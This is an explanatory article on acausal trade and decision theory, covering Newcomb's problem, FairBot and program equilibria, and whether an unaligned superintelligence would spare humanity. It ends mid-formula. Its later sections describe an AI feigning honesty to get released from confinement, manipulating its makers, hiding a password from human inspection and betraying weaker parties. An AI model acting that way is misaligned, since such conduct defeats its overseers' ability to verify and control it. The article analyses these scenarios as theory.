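# Acausal trade and the argument that a superintelligence has reason to spare weaker civilisations

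## Choosing when others can predict the choice

Several writers argue that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, would have a self-interested reason to spare a weaker civilisation that it could easily destroy. Other powerful minds that want weak civilisations to survive would reward it for doing so. These minds could be in distant regions of the universe, in alternative histories, or outside a simulation that the superintelligence mistakes for the real world. The parties need not communicate beforehand, because each can predict what the other would do by modelling it or by reasoning the same way.

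In this debate, sparing a civilisation means leaving it alive and free on at least its home planet. The usual case is an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, that is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humans build an AI that serves them, they should later simulate worlds like ours and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that seizes power but spares its humans. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations, so leaving humans one planet would be a small sacrifice for a chance at ten. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

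The stock example of an unaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser. In Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It is indifferent to humans and values its tenth planet as much as its first, since each yields the same number of paperclips.

Matolcsi's proposal is closely related to acausal trade, an exchange between parties with no causal contact. Each party does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. One condition for such a trade is that each side wants something the other can supply, but a more basic question is how anyone should choose when someone else may already have predicted the choice.

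### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the standard view, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

*Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million. Someone with no money might assign a utility of 1,000 to $1 million and 1,500 to $3 million. The gamble would then have an expected utility of 750, so they would take the certain million. An agent that valued every dollar equally would gamble, because the expected winnings are $1.5 million. The paperclip maximiser values every planet equally in the same way, so simple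 arithmetic gives the number of planets it would need in return for sparing anyone.

The probabilities are harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. He is appealing to dominance: one act dominates another when it turns out better whatever the rest of the world is like. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing. The formula therefore needs the probability of each state of the world *if* one performs the act:

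EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

That "if" has a different meaning in each of three families of theory. All three give the same answer in the student's case, but their answers differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the choice, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

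| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If q is the probability that it is full, taking only that box is worth an expected q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

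Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how the world is. Here "if" means ordinary conditional probability: how likely is a full box, given that I take only one? Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000. Both boxes are worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since the agent gets the million only if the predictor slipped up. One box is the better choice when

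p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which works out to p > 0.5005. A predictor who is right just over 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin, is good enough. With the 99% predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assume, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. The threshold depends on the prizes. Raise the sure $1,000 to $500,000 and the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time.

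A good track record is not enough by itself, though. A predictor who knows that 90% of people take one box could fill the box for everybody. She would be right nine times in ten, but two-boxers would find the million too, so EDT would give no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. EDT favours taking one box only if the box is more likely to be full given that choice than given the other. With the original prizes, the difference must be more than a tenth of a percentage point.

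Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The family includes updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out. They explain the idea with two calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if they differ in design, because both compute the same function. Similarly, a good predictor has a mental model of the agent that runs the agent's own reasoning. An agent who imagines their reasoning favouring two boxes must also imagine the model reaching that result and the box being empty. So a follower of LDT takes one box, based on the same figures of $990,000 against $11,000.

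EDT and LDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in a second case. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Choosing to smoke is then evidence that one will get cancer, but does not cause it. On the simplest version of EDT, the agent abstains and gives up a pleasure without reducing the risk of cancer. LDT and CDT agents both smoke, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and is unaffected by what the agent decides. Defenders of EDT have ways to make the theory permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same repairs can lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

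The theories also disagree when the agent already knows what the other party has done. Derek Parfit's example is a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who can spot a lie 99% of the time will take her to the city only if convinced she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe in the city, paying brings her no further benefit and is not evidence of a better outcome, so followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money. The driver predicts this and leaves them behind. A follower of LDT would pay, so the driver gives her the ride. Such an agent is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. Much of the dispute over sparing weaker civilisations is about whether an AI that already knows it is the strongest thing on its planet should reason this way.

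Philosophers have not settled on an answer to Newcomb's problem. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A predictor with a million dollars to give away is artificial, but the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure and is closer to trade. Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with "cooperate" in place of "take one box" and the other player's move in place of the prediction. Defecting dominates, so two players who follow dominance get $1,000 each.

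Suppose the other player is an exact copy, in an identical room and facing the same choice. A follower of CDT still defects, because the copy's move does not depend causally on hers and she is $1,000 better off defecting whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperating would be near-conclusive evidence that the copy has cooperated too. A follower of LDT also cooperates. She reasons that a single procedure is running in both rooms and can only produce one result, so the only possible outcomes are $1 million each or $1,000 each.

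The other player need not be an exact copy. The earlier calculation also applies to these payoffs, so EDT favours cooperation if the probability that the two players choose alike is above 50.05%. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines near-copies who differ in a childhood memory, or who read the rules in a different font, and argues that the correlation stays strong as long as the differences do not affect the reasoning. But Oesterheld also doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough for this correlation to guide their choices, partly because they usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice. The argument is stronger for strangers about whom one knows almost nothing except that they think about such problems in a similar way.

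This extends the argument from copies in adjoining rooms to civilisations that never meet. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if someone found two calculators at opposite ends of the universe doing the same addition, the likely explanation would be that humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic. The answers would agree, though neither calculator had influenced the other. Two species might likewise arrive separately at the same theory of rational choice. A coincidental resemblance is not enough, since if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green does not change the colour of the other.

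It is much harder to say which things in the world depend on the output of one's reasoning. An agent running a fixed procedure has to imagine that procedure giving an answer that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An exact copy's choice obviously depends on the output of one's reasoning, but it is far from obvious whether the same holds for an alien mind with a different history and different goals.

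### Who the distant parties might be

Cosmology suggests there may be many possible partners for an acausal trade. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark 2007) sorts possible multiverses into four levels. In the first, space continues past the edge of what we can observe, about 4 × 10^26 metres away, with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. If space is infinite and matter is spread evenly enough, everything that could have happened here happens somewhere. Tegmark crudely estimates that the nearest exact copy of a given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away, or nearer if the processes that form planets and life make copies more common. A trading partner would only need to be a civilisation that reasons similarly, not an exact copy. Tegmark described this infinite space as the simplest and most popular model at the time. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, distant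 regions of this space will never come into contact.

The second level consists of other bubbles of space, perhaps with different physical constants. The space between bubbles expands too fast for anyone to cross, even at the speed of light. The third level comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps dividing into branches. A branch in which humans kept control of their AI could exist alongside one in which they lost it, each with its own weight, or measure. Oesterheld cites tentative polls of physicists in which support for this interpretation ranges from 10% to 50%.

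The fourth and most speculative level contains universes with other fundamental equations, on the assumption that whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. A related view in philosophy, modal realism, holds that every possible world is as real as ours. Oesterheld points out that if everything possible happens somewhere no matter what anyone does, it is hard to see why one act should be better than another.

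These considerations can affect a choice even when the agent is uncertain about them. Oesterheld argues that someone who gives even odds to a universe full of other civilisations should lean towards acting as though it exists, because many similar minds there would make the same choice and so more depends on it. This conclusion varies with the agent's values. An agent who cares about average welfare, for instance, might have more influence in a small universe and should lean the other way.

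Simulators are a different kind of distant party. The simulation hypothesis proposes that our world is a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer running a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would be conscious. He estimates that a planet-mass computer could simulate the whole mental history of humanity using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become able to run such simulations and want to, and N the average number each of them runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then fN / (fN + 1). If only one civilisation in 10,000 runs simulations but each of those runs a million, fN is 100 and the share is about 99%. Bostrom therefore concludes only that either almost no civilisations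 become able to run such simulations, or almost none that can are interested, or nearly everyone like us is simulated. He adds that people who have no evidence about which group they belong to should set their confidence that they are simulated equal to that share.

Unlike the other candidates, simulators can give even a follower of CDT reason to care about their rewards. They watch the simulated world and can intervene in it, so a reward from them is an ordinary causal effect of what the AI does. Oesterheld notes that a follower of CDT can likewise have a causal reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent. Suppose the agent gives even odds to being the simulated version and, if she is, still cares what the original gets. Taking one box then gains her $500,000 in expectation, because there is a half chance that her choice causes the box to be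 filled, and costs her $500 in expectation. An AI's decision has no such effect on a civilisation past the cosmic horizon or in another branch, so the AI would have to reason along the lines of EDT or LDT to be swayed by what such a civilisation might do.

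## How parties that never meet could hold to a bargain

Suppose two AIs each control a universe with 100 planets, and nothing can pass between the universes. One AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants staples. In the paperclip AI's universe, 90 planets would each yield a million paperclips. The other ten have the wrong metal for paperclips, and would each yield a million staples but only 100,000 paperclips. The staple AI has the reverse problem, with ten planets that would each yield a million paperclips but only 100,000 staples.

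If the AIs ignore each other, the paperclip AI gets 90 million paperclips from its good planets and one million from its poor ones. If each uses its ten poor planets to make the other's product, the paperclip AI loses that one million but gains ten million in the other universe. Its total rises from 91 million to 100 million, and the staple AI gains as much.

Neither AI will ever see what it gets in return, so the trade only makes sense for an AI that values paperclips wherever they exist. *Acausal trade*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, points out that people have similar preferences. They care about strangers in distant countries and wish that people long dead had not suffered.

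Each AI is also tempted to cheat. The paperclip AI gets a million more paperclips by keeping its poor planets, whatever the staple AI does: 101 million instead of 100 million if the staple AI honours the bargain, and 91 million instead of 90 million if it doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, in a harsher setting. Stuart Armstrong, in a post also called *Acausal Trade*, distinguishes playing against a copy in the next room from playing against a copy in the next universe. Players in neighbouring rooms will interact after they have decided, but players in separate universes never will, so neither can check on the other, complain or retaliate.

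### A trade, step by step

The paperclip AI would first consider which other minds probably exist. It cannot observe any, but greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so it might infer that superintelligences tend to arise elsewhere. It would then consider what they want and what they have to spare. It could do small favours for many possible partners, in proportion to how likely each is to exist and to trade.

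Next it would model how a staple AI makes decisions, to check whether that AI makes paperclips only for those it predicts will make staples. If so, the paperclip AI's choice matters, because a good enough model of the paperclip AI will include that choice. The paperclip AI therefore turns its ten poor planets into staples. The staple AI has gone through the same steps and turns its own ten into paperclips.

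If the AI were going to follow this reasoning and then keep the planets at the last moment, a partner that can predict its behaviour would foresee the betrayal and make no paperclips, because a last-moment change of mind is also part of how the AI behaves.

For the trade to work, then, five things have to be true of each party:

1. It thinks the other party is probable enough to be worth a sacrifice.
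2. It can tell what the other party wants.
3. It can predict whether the other party will comply.
4. Its own compliance depends on that prediction.
5. It still gains after paying all the costs, including the cost of working this out.

The fourth condition is called sensitivity: one party's choice depends on what the other would in fact do, and not merely on a guess about it. The paperclip AI's expected gain from complying shows why sensitivity matters so much:

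(chance of payment if it complies − chance of payment if it does not) × 10 million − 1 million − the cost of the reasoning

If we ignore the resources spent on reasoning, compliance has to raise the chance that the staple AI keeps its side of the bargain by more than ten percentage points. Suppose the staple AI exists with probability e, predicts correctly with probability a, and keeps its side exactly when it predicts compliance. Compliance then raises that chance by e × (2a − 1).

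| Chance that the staple AI exists | Chance that it predicts correctly | Expected gain from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | +2.0 million paperclips |
| 30% | 90% | +1.4 million |
| 30% | 60% | −0.4 million |
| 5% | 100% | −0.5 million |

A partner that probably doesn't exist can still be worth trading with if it predicts well, but a poor predictor isn't, and neither is a perfect one that is too unlikely to exist. If the reasoning used up resources worth 500,000 paperclips, the chance that the staple AI makes paperclips would have to be more than 15 percentage points higher when the paperclip AI cooperates than when it doesn't. If the staple AI made paperclips for everyone, that gap would be zero. The paperclip AI would then keep its planets and still get the paperclips, just as an agent should take both boxes from a predictor who fills them for everybody.

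### Two minds that model each other

The paperclip AI can't predict the staple AI just by simulating it, because the staple AI's decision depends on its own prediction of the paperclip AI. The simulated staple AI would have to simulate the paperclip AI, which would have to simulate the staple AI, and so on, so no simulation would ever reach a decision.

Game theorists study a simplified form of the problem in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses the player's move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of programs a "program equilibrium" if no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple program is enough to sustain cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and in the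 example above, a player who submitted anything else would get at most 91 million instead of 100 million.

Tennenholtz showed that programs of this type can support any outcome the players could bring about, provided it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. For the paperclip AI, that minimum is 91 million.

Comparing texts avoids the regress because nobody has to predict anything, but it only works between exact copies. Andrew Critch observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the other defect against it. A paperclip AI and a staple AI would never have the same code.

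*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a defector.

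Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. A proof of A would make B true, because the second FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, a proof of B would make A true. So a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true.

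The last step uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose arithmetic can prove that *if* a certain statement is provable, then it is true. The theorem states that arithmetic can then prove the statement itself. "A and B" is such a statement, so a proof of it exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents this as surprising because neither program checks whether the other is its copy. The two FairBots can even be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different systems of logic. Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem covers programs with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since verified this type of cooperation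 in Lean, a proof-checking language. Two copies of the program cooperate once their limit on proof length is high enough.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), by Oesterheld, describes several such programs besides FairBot, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. But Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that punishes it for some arbitrary feature of its code.

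The FairBot result also doesn't settle how such programs should split the gains when more than one bargain is possible. The two AIs above could trade ten planets for ten, but the staple AI might hold out for ten planets in return for five. Both AIs would gain from either deal.

### Arguments or simulations

Critch concludes that distant civilisations would do better to reason about each other than to run simulations inside simulations, because a short argument can refer to itself without going on forever. He particularly recommends Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a six-line proof.

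Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates, and call the statement "if x is provable, then x is true" the trigger. Suppose each party cooperates once it can prove the trigger. If x is true, the trigger is also true, because its conclusion is true. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore turn it into a proof of the trigger, and everyone would then cooperate, making x true. So if x is provable, then x is true, which is the trigger itself. Each party can prove the trigger by this reasoning, so they all cooperate.

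Critch expects this kind of reasoning to be used more for working out norms that many civilisations could accept than for one-to-one trades. Some readers who share much of his view doubt that proofs are the right model, because searching for them can take impossibly long and nobody has found a natural way to extend the results far beyond programs like FairBot in the prisoner's dilemma. Another objection is that simulations need not be nested, since a simulator could replace the inner simulation with a simple stand-in. Simulations can also sway an agent that follows causal decision theory.

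Programs can also avoid endless nested simulation by occasionally cooperating without simulating their opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on an earlier program of Oesterheld's that does this with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 5% and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations has an average length of 19 and ends with one that simply cooperates. Each program up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. An AI that cheated by always keeping its poor planets would get this program to cooperate only 5% of the time, and could expect 91.5 million paperclips instead of 100 million.

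This method, unlike a search for proofs, works on programs that nobody can interpret. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can run a large neural network even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

The original method fails with three players because each program has two others to simulate. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, every simulation would start an average of 1.9 new ones, and the total would keep growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number that limits how deep its simulations go. Each program then gives lower limits to the programs it simulates, so the chain has to end.

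If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Without shared random numbers, they can sustain fewer of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and get ten each if all are honest. Their programs can keep all three honest by using shared random numbers. Without them, a pirate who cheats three times out of four can expect more than ten pieces, because the other two detect the cheating independently and cannot coordinate their response.

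AIs in separate universes can't watch the same coin flip, but the paperclip trade doesn't need shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared random numbers are unnecessary when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The trade has this form because ten million extra paperclips are worth the same to the paperclip AI whatever it does with its own planets.

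### Trading without the source code

All these programs receive their opponent's exact code, whereas an AI in another universe would have to guess it. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". Their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the calculations might be far too long to carry out.

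Duclaux and colleagues later relaxed the assumption by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful strategies spread through a population. But in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs to play for them, and deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones even though opponents could read the programs.

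Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that can cooperate without exchanging code. It treats itself as part of the universe and predicts its own actions along with everything else. It takes its own likely action as evidence of what similar agents will do, so it reasons as EDT recommends and cooperates with a copy of itself. The idealised version starts by considering every universe that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. They prove that such agents can predict each other consistently, without an endless regress. A universe full of similar agents also takes less information to describe, so these agents expect from the start that others will somewhat resemble them.

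This is encouraging for trade between superintelligences, but much less so for trade with a weak civilisation, which has to keep its side of the bargain using the minds it has.

### Whether a weak civilisation could take part

As in ordinary trade, the weaker side must have something the stronger side wants. Humans might briefly have something to offer, because they may be able to decide whether to release a powerful AI from the computers that confine it.

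Suppose people hold a paperclip maximiser and will release it only if it will leave them half of the universe-shard, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. Once free, the AI could take everything, and keeping its word would mean giving up half. It is then in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, who has reached the city and must decide whether to pay the driver as she promised. A hitchhiker who follows logical decision theory (LDT) pays only because the driver can spot a lie. If he gave a lift to anyone who looked reasonably honest, she would have no reason to pay.

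Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that humans would be like the second driver. They might study the AI, find that it seems to use something like LDT, and estimate a 50% chance that it keeps its word. Their expected share would then be a quarter of the universe-shard, which could look better than waiting for a rival to release something worse. But an AI that planned to betray them would pass the same inspection. The chance of release is the same whether or not the AI is honest, so the gap in the formula above is zero, and betrayal gets the AI twice as many paperclips.

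Soares compares people who release an AI on a guess to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A cooperate-rock cooperates whatever the other party does, so the other party loses nothing in that encounter by exploiting it. On this view, followers of logical decision theory (LDT) cooperate with one another when it gets them more of what they want, not because they are especially kind. Cooperating with a cooperate-rock doesn't get them more, so they have no reason to do it unless enough powerful agents would punish anyone who exploited such rocks.

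Barasz and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with programs. They considered it a flaw that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so they designed PrudentBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

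To show why that is reasonable, they imagine someone with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. The patient could reciprocate by going out and spreading it. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. They add that the situation would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. Soares claims that humans facing a superintelligence are in the position of the ordinary virus.

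If humans would otherwise keep the AI locked up, it would have some reason to make its mind easier to understand, so that they could see it was honest. But it would have a stronger reason to look honest while planning to cheat, because it would then go free without having to keep its side of the bargain. If its mind is a vast array of numbers that nobody fully understands, an honest AI can offer no evidence that a dishonest one couldn't fake.

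An AI might also be honest only with those able to check. Soares imagines one that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans cannot read. It cooperates with an alien superintelligence that finds the password, and cheats the humans who can't. The AI can therefore exploit its makers without losing its more capable trading partners, unless the extra complexity deters some of them.

### How sure the AI would have to be

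Someone might reply that humans don't need half the universe-shard and could settle for a single star system, about one part in 10^24 of it. Suppose the AI assigns probability s to its release having depended on whether it would later hand over that star system. If it did, keeping the bargain gained the AI about 10^24 star systems in exchange for one. A paperclip maximiser that reasons updatelessly should therefore hand over the star system if s × 10^24 is greater than 1. To justify handing over nothing, it has to be surer than 10^24 to 1 that the humans were only guessing.

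Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that sure. He estimates that it would need as much evidence as about 75 independent coin tosses provide. The exact figure is closer to 80, which is still not much for a mind that can devote a star's worth of resources to the question. It could scan the brains of the people who released it and check the records of what they examined. If they never looked at the part of its code that would have given it away, they could not have been responding to it.

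He also argues that what matters to a particular unaligned AI is whether the humans would have acted differently if *it* had been the kind to keep its word. He warns against answering this by comparing different AIs, even though people may well be more likely to release an aligned AI than an unaligned one, and by far more than one part in 10^24.

Asking for less doesn't help against this argument, since the AI must be even surer that it owes nothing to justify refusing a smaller payment. If the AI counted only the mass of the Earth, about 1/330,000 of the Sun's, it would need odds of roughly 3 × 10^29 to 1. The argument also leaves almost no room for the AI to be wrong about how such bargains work. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a consideration it had misunderstood favoured paying would be enough to justify paying, unless equally remote considerations weighed against it. Soares allows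 that his numbers could be wrong and that humans might get something very small. He also agrees that a star system would be easier to get from an AI whose goals are resource-satiable, meaning almost fully satisfied by a small share of the available resources.

Soares raises other problems besides sensitivity. The humans would have to check how much the AI was offering, and prevent it from making a deal with a rival project that would accept less. They would also have to specify what they wanted in terms that had the right meaning inside the AI's mind. All of this assumes that the AI has not manipulated them into releasing it, which Soares considers far more likely.

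### If humans could verify the bargain

Soares then argues that anyone who could verify such a deal would not need it. To trust the AI, humans would have to read its mind well enough to confirm that it would later do something good for them *because of a bargain*. Confirming that an AI would do good things unconditionally should be easier, so they could look for a friendly AI and release that instead.

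Humans might not even have to write the AI that keeps the bargain themselves. Soares describes humans who build a paperclip maximiser and will store it on a disk unless it produces the code of a new AI that would verifiably use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human values. If it refuses, they try another maximiser.

This seems right, but only up to a point. People might be able to recognise a friendly AI long before they could create one, because checking a design can be much easier than inventing one. That supports Soares's conclusion, since they could then have another AI do the inventing. His argument is weaker if humans could verify only something narrow, such as a commitment to leave the Earth alone. They could then make a modest deal without being able to recognise an AI that fully shared their values. They would still need to be sure that nothing else in the AI's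 mind could override the commitment.

### Leaving the trade to a successor

One reply accepts nearly all of this but holds that a future AI, rather than present-day humans, would do the trading. In some histories, humans or creatures like them build an AI that shares their values and becomes as capable as any unaligned AI. It could model a distant unaligned AI in detail, work out whether that AI had spared its makers, and reward it only if it had. Humans in the histories where the AI was unaligned would then benefit from a bargain between two superintelligences, much as a child can benefit from a life insurance policy she could not have negotiated.

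The successor would not be a cooperate-rock, which cooperates whatever the other party does, so this proposal answers the objection that humans were only guessing. But it assumes that a successor exists somewhere, or that the unaligned AI will trade with one that merely might have existed. Soares objects that being 20% confident of success doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed. The outcome may already be almost fixed even though people are uncertain about it, in which case nearly all branches could end the same way.

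Defenders reply that an updateless AI would act on the probabilities as they stood before it learned how things turned out. It could then trade with a successor that never came to exist, as long as the successor's existence had once seemed likely enough. This is a lot to expect of the AI, which would be giving up real planets in its own universe when it might already know that it will get nothing in return.

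The reply also assumes that a civilisation's incompetence does not carry over to the AI that trades for it. Soares doubts that capable civilisations would want to insure incapable ones, because they could find better partners, ones able to see them and respond to what they do. But the AI does the trading, not the people who built it, and a civilisation that succeeded only by luck could still end up with an AI that reasons as well as any other.

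The successor must also work out which unaligned AIs are worth trading with and what they want, without being able to observe them. It must then be willing to give up planets it could use at home for the sake of people it will never meet. Soares therefore objects to describing this as humans trading with the AI. In his view, humans would have lost their entire universe-shard and would be relying on someone else's competence and compassion.

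## The argument from shared reasoning: sparing the weak because someone may be stronger

A weak civilisation might also survive without trading anything. Oesterheld imagines the leader of an advanced civilisation discovering a far more primitive, poorly defended one. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. But this universe contains many civilisations, and most conceal themselves to some extent, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to ignore the advisers if the choices of different civilisations are correlated strongly enough.

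The argument has five steps:

1. A powerful agent may be weaker than someone else who could destroy it.
2. Some of those stronger parties reason as it does about how to treat the weak, and so reach the same decision.
3. Its own policy towards the weak is therefore evidence of how they will treat it (the reading of evidential decision theory, or EDT), or fixes how they will treat it (the reading of logical decision theory, or LDT).
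4. A better chance of surviving such an encounter is worth more to the agent than sparing the weak costs it.
5. It should therefore spare the weak.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) rejects the third step unless the stronger civilisation happens to be watching.

### Superrationality

The second step rests on superrationality, which the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) explains through a prisoner's dilemma he sent to 20 friends and colleagues in 1983. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to the others, and played that choice against all 19. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but each player did better by defecting, whatever the others chose.

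Hofstadter argues that if reasoning leads to an answer at all, it leads every good reasoner to the same one, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. He concludes that the players will all send in the same letter, so each should choose the one that earns them $57 apiece rather than $19. He thinks this holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. He calls a group superrational if its members rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on.

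Fourteen of the 20 defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The two cooperators whose explanations Hofstadter quotes had not followed his reasoning either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about cooperating, and Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time and assumed that the others were like him, so he expected six or seven of them to cooperate. But he then treated his own choice as unrelated to theirs and worked out his best reply, which was to defect.

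So intelligent people who face the same problem do not automatically reason alike. Hofstadter also noticed that a little doubt can spread. In another game, each of 20 people can take a certain $100 or hold out for $1,000, which they get only if nobody takes the $100. Someone who wavers slightly will suspect that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Holding out pays only if each of the other 19 is at least 89% likely to do the same. Sparing the weak is less fragile, because an agent needs only one merciful superior to save it, even if a thousand others elsewhere are ruthless.

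### Helping someone who cannot repay

Hofstadter's players could all benefit one another, but a primitive civilisation has nothing to give its conqueror. Oesterheld addresses this with a game he calls the donation ladder. Everyone on a long list of people who make decisions in a similar way receives the same letter. Each can give $5 to the next person on the list or keep $2. Nobody knows their own position or can repay the person above them.

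Someone who follows CDT keeps the $2. A superrational player gives, because the person above is in the same position and will probably make the same choice, and receiving $5 is better than keeping $2. Even if the choices do not match perfectly, giving is better as long as it makes the person above more than 40 percentage points more likely to give, since 40% of $5 is $2.

Among civilisations of unequal power, help can only pass from the stronger to the weaker. An agent can spare a weaker civilisation in the hope that a different, stronger one will spare it.

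An agent that exempts itself from cooperating gives itself no reason to expect cooperation from others. Oesterheld describes a player called Dennis who decides that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis would do very well if everyone followed this rule, but his reasons for choosing it don't apply to the other players. At most, his choice is a sign that a player called Dana will exempt herself in the same way. Half-hearted cooperation does not work either, because it correlates with half-hearted cooperation elsewhere. For example, an AI that killed a civilisation and kept only scans of its people's brains should expect a stronger AI to treat it in a similar way.

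### When sparing pays

A simple model, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how much depends on what the agent wants. Sparing the weak pays if

p_w × d × g > p_s × c

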